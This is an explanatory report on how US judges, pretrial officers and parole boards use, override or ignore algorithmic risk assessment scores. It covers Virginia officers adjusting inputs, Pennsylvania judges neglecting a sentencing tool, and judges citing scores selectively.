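# How judges and other officials follow or resist algorithmic recommendations

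## What a judge is given and what the judge may do with it

A risk assessment instrument turns facts about a person into a score for the chance of some outcome, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. Courts in the United States use these scores when setting bail and sentencing, and parole boards use them when deciding whom to release early. Immigration agencies and child welfare offices have similar tools. A person usually makes the final decision after reading the score, which often comes with a suggested action.

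Outsiders can't easily tell whether a judge who receives a recommendation really makes the decision. A judge who releases a defendant after a recommendation to release may have studied the file and come to the same view, or may have signed without reading it. The court's records look the same either way. The first step in telling the two apart is to find out what the judge was given and what the rules allowed the judge to do with it.

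### What the official sees

Researchers have studied bail more closely than the other decisions. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and on what terms. The judge may accept a promise to return (release on own recognizance), require supervision or a sum of money, or refuse release. The scores used in bail decisions estimate the chance of pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being rearrested while awaiting trial.

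The judge may have little information besides the risk assessment. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes four Utah counties where the judge makes the first decision from a file, with no hearing and nobody arguing for either side. The judge sees the charges and a paragraph or two sworn by the arresting officer, and can look up the defendant's criminal history online. The judge also received a printout of the risk assessment in cases that the experiment assigned to include one. In Kentucky, judges made the decision by telephone between 2011 and 2013, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). A court officer called the judge within a day of the booking, described the incident and the defendant, and got an answer in a few minutes. If the score came up, the judge heard only "low", "moderate" or "high", not the points behind it. Dane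 County, Wisconsin, holds a hearing, and *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) notes that the prosecutor sometimes adds facts about the arrest.

Parole boards can have much more information. Until the law changed in 2024, Louisiana's board had a risk score, the prisoner's disciplinary record, the courses he had finished, and the views of the warden and the victims. It could also question him in person.

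### One defendant and nine factors

Four states and more than a hundred counties and cities use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail instrument, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA*. Researchers Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp built it for the foundation now called Arnold Ventures and finished in 2013. According to a factsheet from Stanford Law School (2019), they used about 750,000 past cases of people released at some point before trial. They ran logistic regressions, a standard method for estimating how much each fact shifts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and rounded the odds ratios to make scoring easier.

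The result is a points table, published in full in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's four-page *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). In an invented example, the police have arrested a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and he missed one court date last year. He has no felony or violent convictions and has never been sentenced to jail or prison.

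| Fact about him | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| What the judge sees | Score 4 of 6 | Score 5 of 6 | No violence flag |

The other factors (a violent current charge, a felony record, violent convictions, an older missed court date, a past sentence to incarceration) add nothing in his case. The pending charge adds the most to his arrest score, though it may never end in a conviction. His age adds nearly as much. A 23-year-old man with the same record would have 5 points and a score of 4.

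A score of 5 is a position on a scale, not a probability. In the developers' data, 48 percent of people who scored 5 were arrested again, but the printout that Imai and colleagues describe does not include that percentage. It lists the scores, the nine inputs, the events behind them and the recommendation. The percentage for a given score can also vary by place. In the original data, 55 percent of people with the top score were arrested again. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) found a rate of about 40 percent in felony cases in two New Mexico court districts.

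This procedure doesn't need machine learning, and that is typical. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most instruments in use rely on old-fashioned statistics. They found only one real application of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Researchers disagree about COMPAS, the best-known commercial tool, whose vendor publishes little about how it works. Albright calls it a black-box machine learning model, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point to reconstructions suggesting that it is close to a weighted sum.

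### The same score, different advice

So far the defendant has only a prediction, an estimate of how likely each outcome is. A recommendation is an action, such as release or detention, that a policy attaches to a prediction. The decision-making framework is the table or rule that converts a risk level, and often the type of charge, into a recommendation. PSA scores work the same way everywhere, but judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and other officials negotiate the frameworks county by county or state by state.

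This makes a large difference. Under the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, scores of 4 and 5 put the young man at the fourth of five levels, release under intensive supervision, with two meetings and two phone calls a month. In California, the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, would have him get reminders of his court dates, check in by phone and meet any conditions particular to his case. When Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) studied Dane County in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, the county used a blunter rule, since changed, that recommended cash bail if either score reached 5. That rule would have recommended cash bail for him but not for the 23-year-old with the same record.

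Where to draw such a line is a policy choice that data on rearrests cannot settle. Kentucky's earlier instrument ran from 0 to 24 points, and from June 2011 state law recommended release without money bail for everyone below 14. That covered 90 percent of cases, at a time when judges were granting such release in 32 percent. Albright calculates that a line matching the judges' existing habits would have fallen at about 4. The legislature set the line higher because it wanted more people released. Some recommendations do not depend on the score. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) point out that in New Jersey a murder charge brings a recommendation of "no release" whatever the scores are.

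An override, a decision that departs from the recommendation, is therefore ambiguous to anyone studying judges. The judge may think the prediction is wrong for this defendant, or may accept the prediction but disagree with the county about what to do with a defendant who scores 5.

### How much freedom the judge has

Albright sorts the possible arrangements by how much they rely on the algorithm:

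- No algorithm: the official decides unaided.
- Prediction only: the official gets a score or a risk level and no advice on how to use it.
- Prediction plus recommendation: the official also gets a suggested action.
- Binding rule: the score determines the outcome.

In 2011, Kentucky began giving judges a recommendation along with its risk prediction, without changing how it calculated risk. This let Albright measure the effect of the recommendation alone, and it changed decisions considerably.

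Recommendations also differ in how binding they are. A recommendation is advisory if it is one input among others, as in Dane County, where the judge may accept, modify or ignore it. It is presumptive if it applies by default unless the official gives reasons for departing from it. Kentucky's was presumptive after 2011, though the reason could be as short as "flight risk", spoken over the phone. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* uses "presumptive" more loosely, for the conditions that local officials think typically fit a given pair of scores when nothing else is known, and objects to calling these conditions recommendations. A judge may therefore have to give reasons in one "presumptive" county but not in another.

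A recommendation is binding if it is the decision itself. Louisiana came close to this for parole in 2024, when its legislature made a low-risk rating a condition of release, though a low-risk prisoner still has to persuade the board. The state's scoring tool, TIGER, relies mostly on facts a prisoner cannot change, such as his age at first arrest. ProPublica, reporting with Verite News, compared two men with the same TIGER score and similar records. Alonzo Allen went before the board in 2021 as a moderate risk. A board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to free him. Calvin Alexander had a hearing set for September 2024, but prison officials cancelled it because of his score.

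Written rules determine only what officials may do with a recommendation. Researchers who observe officials at work have found decoupling, a gap between how an organisation says a tool is used and how its staff use it. Judges might always follow advice they are free to ignore, or routinely depart from it even when they must explain each departure.

### Why keep a person, and what can go wrong

One reason to leave the decision with a person is private information, meaning facts available to the decision-maker but not to the algorithm. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, *X* stands for the recorded facts, such as age and past convictions, and *U* for everything relevant that the instrument has no input for, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. The instrument's prediction is *f*(*X*), a function of the recorded facts alone. The judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *ε* is noise, meaning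 anything that sways the estimate but has little bearing on risk, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's tiredness.

The same hearing can produce both *U* and *ε*. It lets the judge notice real remorse, but a good performance can also mislead the judge. The amount of private information also varies with the procedure. A Utah judge reading a short affidavit on a screen has far less of it than a parole board that can question the prisoner, so the case for trusting the Utah judge's departures is weaker, at least on this ground.

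The other reason is that judges have to consider more than risk. A sentencing judge also weighs deserved punishment and deterrence. At bail, the law limits the aims to court attendance and public safety, but someone still has to decide how many people it is worth jailing to prevent one new arrest. Two judges who agree on every prediction can still disagree about that number.

Critics worry about two failures, automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias means giving a computer's advice more weight than the evidence for it warrants. At its extreme, it could lead to wholesale deference, where officials approve nearly every recommendation with little or no separate judgment of the case. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a computer's advice even where it is better than one's own judgment. Both failures depend on how much weight the advice deserves, so counting how often officials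 follow it doesn't measure either one. Frequent agreement may be sensible if the tool is excellent, but not if it is poor.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide the research into three questions. Does the tool predict well? Does it predict better than people do? What happens to decisions when people get its advice?

Studies of the first question can be done without a judge. They usually report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to miss court or be rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. One review of six bail instruments found values from 0.64 to 0.73, which is clearly better than chance but far from perfect. These values don't show whether a judge would do better or worse. Studies of the second question compare deciding without an algorithm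 to following one as a binding rule, two systems that most courts do not have. The best-known positive result, from Kleinberg and colleagues in 2018, used a machine learning model built for the study, so it doesn't show how well the points tables that judges actually receive would perform.

Even a tool that does beat the judge may not help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 bail cases each have a right answer. The tool is wrong in 20, the judge alone is wrong in 25, and in 15 of those cases both are wrong. They then disagree in 15 cases, and the tool is right in 10 of them. What the advice does depends on where the judge gives way:

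| On seeing the advice, the judge | Decisions matching the tool | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| changes nothing | 85 | 25 |
| gives way only in the 5 cases where the judge was right | 90 | 30 |
| gives way only in the 10 cases where the tool was right | 95 | 15 |
| always gives way | 100 | 20 |

The same judge using the same tool can make anywhere from 15 to 30 errors. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation, whatever the reason. It is 85 percent for a judge whom the advice did not influence, so a court or a critic would be wrong to cite that figure as evidence that judges rely on the tool or rubber-stamp its recommendations.

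Real cases are harder to score than these because outcomes are known only for the people who were released, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court, so errors in detaining people cannot be observed directly.

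## Tracing how staff shape the score before a judge sees it

In the invented cases above, the judge received the tool's recommendation directly, but in many American courts a pretrial officer works between the two. The officer collects facts about the defendant, enters them in the software and sends the judge a report with the result. Officers can follow or resist the tool at each step, before any hearing. An evaluator who only compares scores with judges' rulings will miss this and may attribute an officer's choice to the judge.

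Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, studied these officers at work and interviewed 74 people in two rounds. The first 26 were supervisors and data analysts in 11 states, most from places that had won grants to reduce their jail populations. For the second round she chose Virginia, where all 35 pretrial agencies used the same instrument and database under one state department, so that other differences between offices would be easier to see. She interviewed 48 people there, including 16 public defenders and one judge. She also visited eight jurisdictions, where she shadowed officers, watched bail hearings and went into two jails. Interviews like these can establish that a practice exists and how it works, but not how often it happens.

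### From the jail to the score

Virginia's instrument, the VPRAI, has eight factors worth up to 14 points. The state's manual for officers, the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument* (2021), gives the weights. A felony charge of drugs, theft or fraud adds 3 points. Current supervision, another pending charge, a past conviction and a history of drug abuse add 2 each. Two missed court dates, two violent convictions and unemployment add 1 each. The total puts the defendant at one of six risk levels. A framework called the Praxis then combines the level with the type of charge and recommends release, with or without supervision, or detention.

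Officers can take most of this from official records. For employment and drug use they depend largely on a jail interview, and jail staff have to bring the defendant to them. Some interviews never take place. Officers told Riley that some jail staff never passed on the offer of an interview, or made it without explaining what it was for. They also suspected staff of falsely reporting refusals to save themselves the work. One manager raised this with the sheriff, without success. Pretrial officers may also decide that a defendant is too drunk or hostile to interview.

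A missing score can hurt the defendant, because a judge may take it as a refusal to cooperate. It can also mislead an evaluator, because officers have to pick a reason for each missing investigation from a list, and a defendant whom nobody asked can end up under "declined". The department's *VPRAI/Praxis Frequently Asked Questions* (2018) tells officers to delete an assessment if the defendant makes bail before they finish it, and to record the person as released on bond before the interview. Defendants with scores are therefore unlikely to be a random sample of those arrested.

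Virginia is replacing the VPRAI with the Public Safety Assessment, which doesn't require an interview. According to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Report on Pretrial Services Agencies* (2025), the first three agencies to switch scored nearly every eligible defendant in fiscal year 2025, which they had not done with the VPRAI. The department expects to complete the change statewide by the end of 2028. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 526* (2026) replaced officers' duty to interview defendants with a duty to assess their risk, and the Code of Virginia's *Pretrial Services Act* now lists interviews as optional.

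### What counts as a job

Two officers in the same Virginia agency gave Riley different rules for the employment factor. One counted any work that filled 20 hours a week, whether or not the person paid tax on it. The other required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. The state manual requires 20 hours, worked "regularly and consistently", so the second officer had the hours wrong but could defend excluding odd jobs.

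Drug history is less clearly defined. One officer looked for explicit evidence, such as counselling, a drug conviction or a positive test. An officer in another office relied on conversation, and pointed out that "a while" can mean two or three years to an officer and three days to an addict. The manual lists past drug treatment as a possible sign of drug abuse and sets no limit on how long ago it was.

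Small differences like these can decide the recommendation. In an invented example, police arrest a man for illegally carrying a concealed weapon, which the Praxis groups with violent felonies. He has another charge pending and one earlier conviction, which together give him 4 points. He works 25 hours a week and had drug treatment ten years ago.

| How the officer answers | Points | Risk level | Praxis recommendation |
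|---|---|---|---|
| Employed, no history of drug abuse | 4 | 2 | Release, with weekly meetings |
| Not employed, no history of drug abuse | 5 | 3 | Detain |
| Employed, history of drug abuse | 6 | 3 | Detain |
| Not employed, history of drug abuse | 7 | 4 | Detain |

For most types of charge, the two answers matter less. The Praxis recommends releasing people accused of nonviolent offences until they reach 11 points, so below that score a point or two can change only their level of supervision.

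One officer told Riley about testing different answers when a defendant was on the borderline: "I will go back and play with it and change it". The officer wanted to see whether employment or drug history made a difference. They usually didn't, but in the few cases where they did, the officer sometimes gave the defendant the benefit if that seemed legitimate.

Either answer may be defensible for someone on the edge of a definition. But this officer was choosing the answer with the result in mind. The database would then record that the officer and the tool agreed, so this kind of resistance can raise the agreement rate.

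An evaluator can look for signs that officers adjusted answers. For people facing violent felony or firearm charges who have no recorded drug history, the employment answer decides between release and detention if their other factors total exactly 4 points, but not if they total 3 or 5. If officers marked an unusually high or low share of people as employed at exactly 4 points, that would suggest they were adjusting answers, though it wouldn't identify the individual cases.

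Dropping the interview removes these two factors but leaves others open to interpretation. The Public Safety Assessment counts violent convictions, and someone has to decide which local offences are violent. The pretrial manager of a rural county told Riley that some counties in her state received finished scores, others received the value of each factor, and others worked from raw data with little guidance. The state agency had told them all to fill in the software's fields in whatever way made most sense to them.

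### Overriding openly, or adding a note

After the Praxis produces a recommendation, a Virginia officer separately enters "release," "detain" or "no recommendation." An officer who departs from the Praxis has to give a reason, and the department advises getting a supervisor's approval. Each agency must agree with the Praxis in at least 85 percent of cases.

Riley describes this guideline as a limit on individual officers, but the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services manual applies it to each agency as a whole. An agency with four equally busy officers could stay within it if three of them overrode 5 percent of recommendations and the fourth overrode 45 percent. Officers' habits do vary. One officer told Riley that nobody should override the tool. Another, in a neighbouring jurisdiction, overrode it so freely that the state questioned him, though he never faced a sanction.

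Officers can also influence the judge without using up the allowance. The report has a space for "mitigating / aggravating considerations", meant for risk information that the score leaves out. The manual's examples are a criminal history that dates back 20 years and a long history of alcohol abuse, which the VPRAI doesn't count. An officer can leave a recommendation to release in place and add a paragraph that makes release look reckless. The case still counts as agreement in the database, and Riley identifies these notes as one way around the 15 percent guideline.

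Staff who have no formal override find other ways to influence judges. One interviewee described a head of pretrial services who brought cake to the judges' meetings and had found a way to get her supervisors' written narratives into the papers judges review.

Virginia's database can also misrepresent the judge's behavior. It compares the judge's decision with the officer's recommendation, which may differ from the Praxis. If the Praxis recommends release but the officer recommends detention and the judge detains, the database counts the judge as following the recommendation. An evaluator who compares the judge with the Praxis will count an override, and may not notice that the officer departed from the tool first. The comparison also treats money bail as release, even for a defendant who can't pay it.

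The entries may not be the ones that applied at the first hearing. The software keeps only the latest recommendation and decision, so in 2018 the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services advised officers to overwrite the old ones when they change a recommendation for a later bail hearing.

### Why officers step in

Some officers had a different idea of safety from the one built into the VPRAI, which predicts missed court dates and new arrests. Several thought that people addicted to drugs were safer in jail than at home, whatever their scores. One described a homeless person who used heroin daily, had no job, friends or family, and would end up "right back here or dead" after release. Riley notes that another officer with the same concern might recommend release and drug counselling.

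Another officer worried about having too little information. If someone with no criminal history faced an arson charge and the tool recommended release, this officer would recommend release too, but only under a plan agreed with a community services agency.

Other officers feared blame or a public outcry. One did not recommend bail for people accused of child sex offences because of "the optics", though the officer acknowledged that many of them had no record. Another recommended against bail in rape cases so that nobody could blame pretrial services for a later attack, telling Riley, "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me". The judge sees only a professional's advice to detain and cannot know that the officer hoped for a different ruling.

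One agency dealt with the same fear more openly. After uncomfortable exchanges with prosecutors, it began printing a disclaimer on every report saying that the recommendation was generated by the software and was not anyone's personal or professional opinion.

Canadian staff had described mixed feelings about risk tools years earlier in *Negotiated Risk* (Hannah-Moffat, Maurutto and Turnbull, 2009), a study of probation that drew on interviews with 71 criminal justice professionals. They welcomed the tools partly because an apparently objective score was easier to defend to the public, but they also relied on their own experience and used their discretion to soften effects they considered discriminatory. In Virginia, by contrast, some officers doubted the score would protect them if the charge was notorious enough. In child welfare, caseworkers often adjusted an algorithm's inputs to serve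 their needs, according to earlier research cited in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024).

### Which interventions leave a trace

Riley calls all of these interventions overrides, including changed answers and persuasive notes. Virginia's manual uses the word only for recorded departures from the Praxis. She sorts the behaviour by four attributes:

- Formality: how far rules, policies or conventions govern it.
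- Traceability: whether it leaves a record, and whether the record leads back to a particular officer.
- Observability: who can see it, such as the judge or the public.
- Enforceability: whether it breaks an explicit rule.

Her definitions, applied to three things a Virginia officer can do, give roughly these results:

| | Formal override | Note without an override | Changing an answer to alter the result |
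|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | High: a set procedure with written reasons | Partial: an official space, loosely defined | None |
| Traceability | Good: name, date and reason | Partial: the text survives, but no field counts it as a departure | Poor: only the final answer, unless the software logs edits |
| Observability | The court sees it; the public doesn't | The court sees it; the public doesn't | Usually only the officer |
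| Enforceability | Breaks a rule if it goes against agency policy or takes the agency past 15 percent | Rarely breaks a rule | Breaks a rule if the answer is false; unclear if the definition is vague |

The 15 percent guideline limits only the formal override, which is the easiest of the three to check. If the state tightened it, officers could use notes and changed answers instead, and the official override rate would fall even if they intervened as much as before.

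Kentucky has gone further in controlling the score. Staff in state-run call centres calculate it using the Public Safety Assessment, without an interview. This makes training and oversight easier, but Riley points out that suppressing discretion requires closer surveillance of staff and leaves them less autonomy. It can also keep officers from using their judgment in unusual cases, where the tool's developers had few similar people to learn from.

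After the call centre has finished, Kentucky's officers can still persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation by choosing what to stress. The state's Supreme Court directs them to report on a defendant's finances, past conduct, criminal record, court attendance and history of drug or alcohol abuse. When Kentucky judges decided bail by telephone, a court officer described the case aloud, so an evaluator had even less to check.

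### Records to request

Access can be difficult. The Code of Virginia exempts pretrial reports from freedom-of-information requests and requires courts to seal them. Justice agencies, treatment agencies and the defendant's own lawyer can ask for a report, but other people need a court order. An outside researcher may do better to begin with figures that identify nobody. A full request would cover:

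- The scoring manual, local definitions and override policy in force at the time of each case.
- A list of everyone eligible for a score, with the reason for each missing one.
- The answer to every factor, the officer who entered it and any log of later changes.
- The tool's recommendation, the officer's recommendation and the judge's decision, each in its own field with any reasons given.
- The report as the judge received it at that hearing, including notes and disclaimers.
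- Override rates for individual officers as well as for the agency.
- The dates of any change in the tool, framework or database. Virginia replaced its database in fiscal year 2025, and the matrix it is introducing in place of the Praxis suggests conditions of release without recommending release or detention.

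## Finding out why judges ignore a score or cite it

Even with all of these records, an evaluator could not tell whether a judge had looked at the score by comparing scores with rulings, because the judge receives most of the facts behind the score anyway, such as the charge and the criminal record.

Court data can show in detail how a judge rules but not why, so researchers who want the reasons have to watch judges at work or ask them. For *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a team from Duke University and Sungkyunkwan University trained a separate machine learning model on each magistrate's rulings in misdemeanor bail hearings in Harris County, Texas. Short formulas could generally predict the decisions, though some judges differed so much that similar defendants received unequal treatment.

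Observing hearings and interviewing judges both have limits. An observer hears only what the judge says aloud, and bail hearings are short, most often about five minutes in the four courts that Esthappan studied for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024). In an interview, a judge can explain more but may misremember a decision or make it sound more orderly than it was. A judge could sincerely claim to treat every defendant as an individual while making decisions that match a short formula.

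Courts can also influence who takes part. Agency administrators approved Esthappan's study in each court and helped to recruit judges, and 27 of the 61 judges then hearing bail cases gave interviews. Virginia's chief justice supported Garrett and Monahan's survey of the state's judges for *Judging Risk*. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, approached 86 Pennsylvania judges by email, post and personal referral, and 15 agreed. Official help may persuade more judges to talk, but it may also make them more careful about criticising a tool their own court adopted.

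### Courts that adopt a tool and carry on as before

The sociologist Angèle Christin compared newsrooms, which had software that counted each article's readers, with criminal courts, which had risk scores. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), she observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015. From 2015 she studied one French and three American criminal courts. Managers in both fields liked to describe their organisations as data-driven.

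Some journalists avoided the reader counts on principle, and many judges and prosecutors did not use the risk scores. Some doubted the tools' reliability because private companies had made them for profit. A former prosecutor told Christin that the results were only as good as the input data, and that "the input is controversial".

Decoupling, in which a court officially adopts a tool but its judges don't use it, can mislead an evaluator who relies on the court's policy documents. Suppose a court announces a new tool, its judges never read the scores, and the release rate doesn't change. A before-and-after comparison would correctly find no effect. A reader might then conclude that the tool predicted badly, or that judges weighed its advice and disagreed, but the result supports neither conclusion because the judges never read the scores.

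In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin (2020) compared fieldwork in a midsized criminal court and a large urban police department. In both places, people resented predictive algorithms because they feared that the tools would devalue their experience (deskilling) and let managers monitor them more closely. Even a tool that scores defendants can be used to monitor judges, because once a database holds a recommendation and a ruling for every case, a supervisor can work out how often each judge departs from the advice.

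Brayne and Christin identified two tactics of resistance. Foot-dragging means using a tool as little or as slowly as one can get away with. Pruss explains data obfuscation as manipulating a system's data until the system is useless. Esthappan, summarising the court research, describes judges who effectively ignored the scores, which they saw as a way to oversee their discretion.

The police came under more direct pressure to use the algorithms, while the legal professionals could ignore them without consequences. Brayne and Christin relate this to differences in hierarchy and managerial oversight. If they are right, tampering should be most common among people who have to use a tool and answer to a supervisor for the results. Virginia's pretrial officers, who work under an agreement guideline and sometimes adjust an answer to change the result, fit that description better than judges, who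 can leave the printout unread and so have no need to falsify anything. Still, police departments and courts differ in many other ways, so comparing them can suggest this explanation but not establish it.

### Pennsylvania's two-word recommendation

Pennsylvania's judges ignored their state's sentencing tool, even though they had little reason to feel watched by it. Courts began using the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020 for people awaiting sentence after a trial or an open plea (a guilty plea with no agreed sentence), except in drunk-driving cases. It adds up points for facts such as age, gender and earlier convictions. Age, for example, adds 5 points for someone under 21 and none for someone over 49. The total, from 0 to 18, puts the person in a low, typical or high risk category.

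A small box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high, and "NA" otherwise. Judges don't see the total or the category, so they can't tell from the box whether the tool rated someone low or high risk.

"Additional Information" is a recommendation to seek more facts, usually by ordering a pre-sentence investigation report from probation officers. The Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission, the state agency that built the tool, expected these reports to help judges identify people for alternative sentences.

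The recommendation contains so little because many people objected to earlier versions. A 2010 state law required the commission to produce an instrument. Between 2017 and 2019, the commission received more than 100 public comments, nearly all hostile, from civil liberties groups, academics, community organisations and probation officers. It responded by removing the most controversial parts one at a time, including the risk score and a chart comparing the defendant with other people.

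Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with three probation officers and four current or former commission staff, to learn how judges used what remained. (Her abstract gives the total as 23, not 22.) She paid two people from a community group that campaigns against life sentences to help plan the questions. One had been in prison, and the other worked with prisoners and their families.

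Pruss found problems at each of the three steps needed for the tool to change a sentence. The judge has to notice the label, order a report they would not otherwise have ordered, and learn something important from it.

Many judges had not noticed the label or did not understand it. Several asked Pruss to show them where it appeared on the form. One refused to believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. All but two had some misconception about it, such as thinking it displayed a risk score.

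The judges also did not want to change when they ordered reports. Some ordered one after every trial, some only after more serious trials, and some almost never. A report can take 60 days or longer, and a defendant may spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep people in jail for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so".

Nearly half the judges did not find the reports helpful, partly because those in many counties, including the two largest, contained facts that a judge could get by talking to the defendant. Judges said that a report never dramatically changed their minds about a sentence.

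Only two of the 15 regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected the decision to order a report. An agreement rate would not have shown this. A judge who orders a report after every trial counts as agreeing with every "Additional Information" label in those cases, even the labels he never reads, while one who almost never orders reports appears to override most of them.

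Fifteen volunteers cannot give a reliable percentage for the whole state. But judges who agree to an interview about a risk tool probably know more about it than most, and some judges declined because they knew nothing about it, so neglect may be even more common statewide than in the sample. Pruss discloses that she regularly supports campaigns against such technology, which might make a reader wary of her conclusions. The commission had the opposite interest, but its own analysis found no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports.

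Pennsylvania may be an extreme case. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, most judges said they usually decided in line with their bail tool's recommendations.

### Does distrust explain the neglect?

Some Pennsylvania judges supported risk assessment but did not regularly consult the tool, so lack of confidence, a common explanation for ignoring an algorithm, does not fully account for their behavior. Four of the 15 judges were vocal advocates of risk instruments, yet only one of them claimed to consult this one regularly. Another, a self-described "cheerleader" for such tools, preferred the more detailed one that the county's probation department already used in its reports.

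Pruss adds that a slight majority of the judges supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process. Many wanted more data when sentencing, such as evidence on how different sentences affect reoffending. A judge could object to the tool's racial bias and later call risk assessment a science that courts should use.

She finds some evidence that judges feared deskilling, but not enough to explain why they ignored the tool. One judge said at the start of the interview that voters had elected "a judge, not a robot". Nine said, unprompted, that judges don't like being told what to do, though each claimed to be an exception. But nobody was using the tool to monitor judges, and most of the judges said they followed the state's sentencing guidelines, which limit their discretion far more than a suggestion to order a report.

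Pruss points instead to three organisational causes. Counties had settled into different habits for ordering reports. The commission, trying to satisfy its critics, had moved the tool from the sentence itself to a decision that judges did not want to change. Information about the tool also reached judges poorly. The pandemic disrupted the planned training, and the usual channels were unreliable too, as when one judge had a judicial education session running in the background during the interview.

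Pruss's best evidence is the advocates who ignored the tool, although there were only three. Her argument is weaker where she treats distrust as secondary partly because it came up later in the interviews, when she probed for other concerns. That order may partly reflect her interview guide, which asks early on whether the judge had concerns about the tool's introduction but leaves risk assessment in general until near the end.

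Before any judge saw the form, critics who distrusted the instrument persuaded the commission to strip it down, and judges then found the stripped-down version useless. Pruss accepts that distrust explains much of the public resistance. Her interviews can't show whether judges would have used the original score and chart or resisted as the professionals in Christin's fieldwork did.

She calls the judges' neglect "algorithm aversion," but the term fits badly if it means rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgment. Some of these judges did not know the advice existed, and nobody had shown that following it would improve sentencing. For a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence, following it could have meant more time in jail.

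### When a judge likes the answer

Other judges know the score well but mention it only sometimes. During California's debate over bail reform, Margaret Dooley-Sammuli of the American Civil Liberties Union complained that judges rely on computer programs only "when they like the answer" (Undark, *A Calculating Look at Criminal Justice*, 2018). Esthappan's interviews help explain why judges like or dislike the answer.

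The 27 judges worked in four large urban counties, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West. Each county used a different tool, and the scores were advisory. The interviews were held over Zoom between July 2022 and July 2023 and lasted 52 minutes on average. Esthappan also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders, and spent 50 hours observing hearings, all in the Midwest county. The findings are based on the judges' accounts and some of these observations, with no direct citations of the interviews with lawyers and officers, so they include little from the people best placed to contradict a judge.

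The same judge often welcomed the scores in some cases and dismissed them in others, depending on which pressure mattered most in the case. Esthappan had expected judges to do one or the other.

Caseload was one such pressure. Judges received files as the clerk called the case, and in three of the counties a shortage of public defenders often left people without a lawyer. A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown said that he normally looked for the reasons behind a high score to see whether he agreed with it, but that he went straight to the score if he had just run into court and had not read the file. Judge Williams doubted the interview data behind her county's scores and learned little from those in the middle, but she still found very high and very low scores useful.

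These accounts suggest that judges lean on the score when they are short of time. If so, judges should agree with it more often on days with long dockets, at least in cases with extreme scores, and an evaluator could check this in court records. The comparison would have to allow for differences in the cases, since a busy Monday may bring in more weekend arrests for minor offences.

Judges also used the scores selectively to deal with conflicting legal duties. The law required them to impose the least restrictive conditions that would work, and also to protect the public. Judge Miller advised following the tool for anyone likely to be released on a promise to return, because its data were more accurate than a judge's instinct. For other cases, he compared it to lane markings that a driver sometimes has to cross. Many judges made exceptions for charges they considered especially serious.

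Judge Garcia set aside both high and low scores. She dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old caught with about a tenth of a gram of crack because the score was based on a long criminal history. She also distrusted low scores in gun cases because weapons did not affect the score, and she was particularly worried about extended magazines, which hold extra ammunition.

Several months after that interview, Esthappan watched Garcia's court. Garcia decided six cases in half an hour, using a standard script. In the seventh, a man faced felony battery charges involving an extended magazine, and his public defender pointed to his low score. Garcia interrupted and ordered him detained, saying that the charge outweighed the score.

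This is unusually good evidence about her reasons, because she had explained the rule before Esthappan saw her apply it. It is harder to say whether the rule is sound. Esthappan argues that judges use their own moral views of certain charges to decide when a score counts. That may be right, but the presence of a weapon, which the tool ignores, could also help a judge predict danger. Testing this would require data on what happened after similar defendants were released.

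Judges also had a political reason to cite a score. If someone they released hurt another person, the story could reach the news, while a needless detention would go unnoticed. Judges in the South county called this fear a rule, and one defined it as not wanting to be in tomorrow's newspaper for today's decision.

Judges can use a score to deflect some of the blame for a decision. Judge Hall admitted he sometimes cited one to justify "something that a victim doesn't want us to do". If a victim wanted the defendant locked up, Hall could say the court was following a risk assessment and the statute. Most of the hearings Esthappan watched opened with the stock sentence "The decisions I make today are guided by a statistically validated risk assessment." When a score was inconvenient, judges said "despite the risk score" and moved on to brief remarks about the case.

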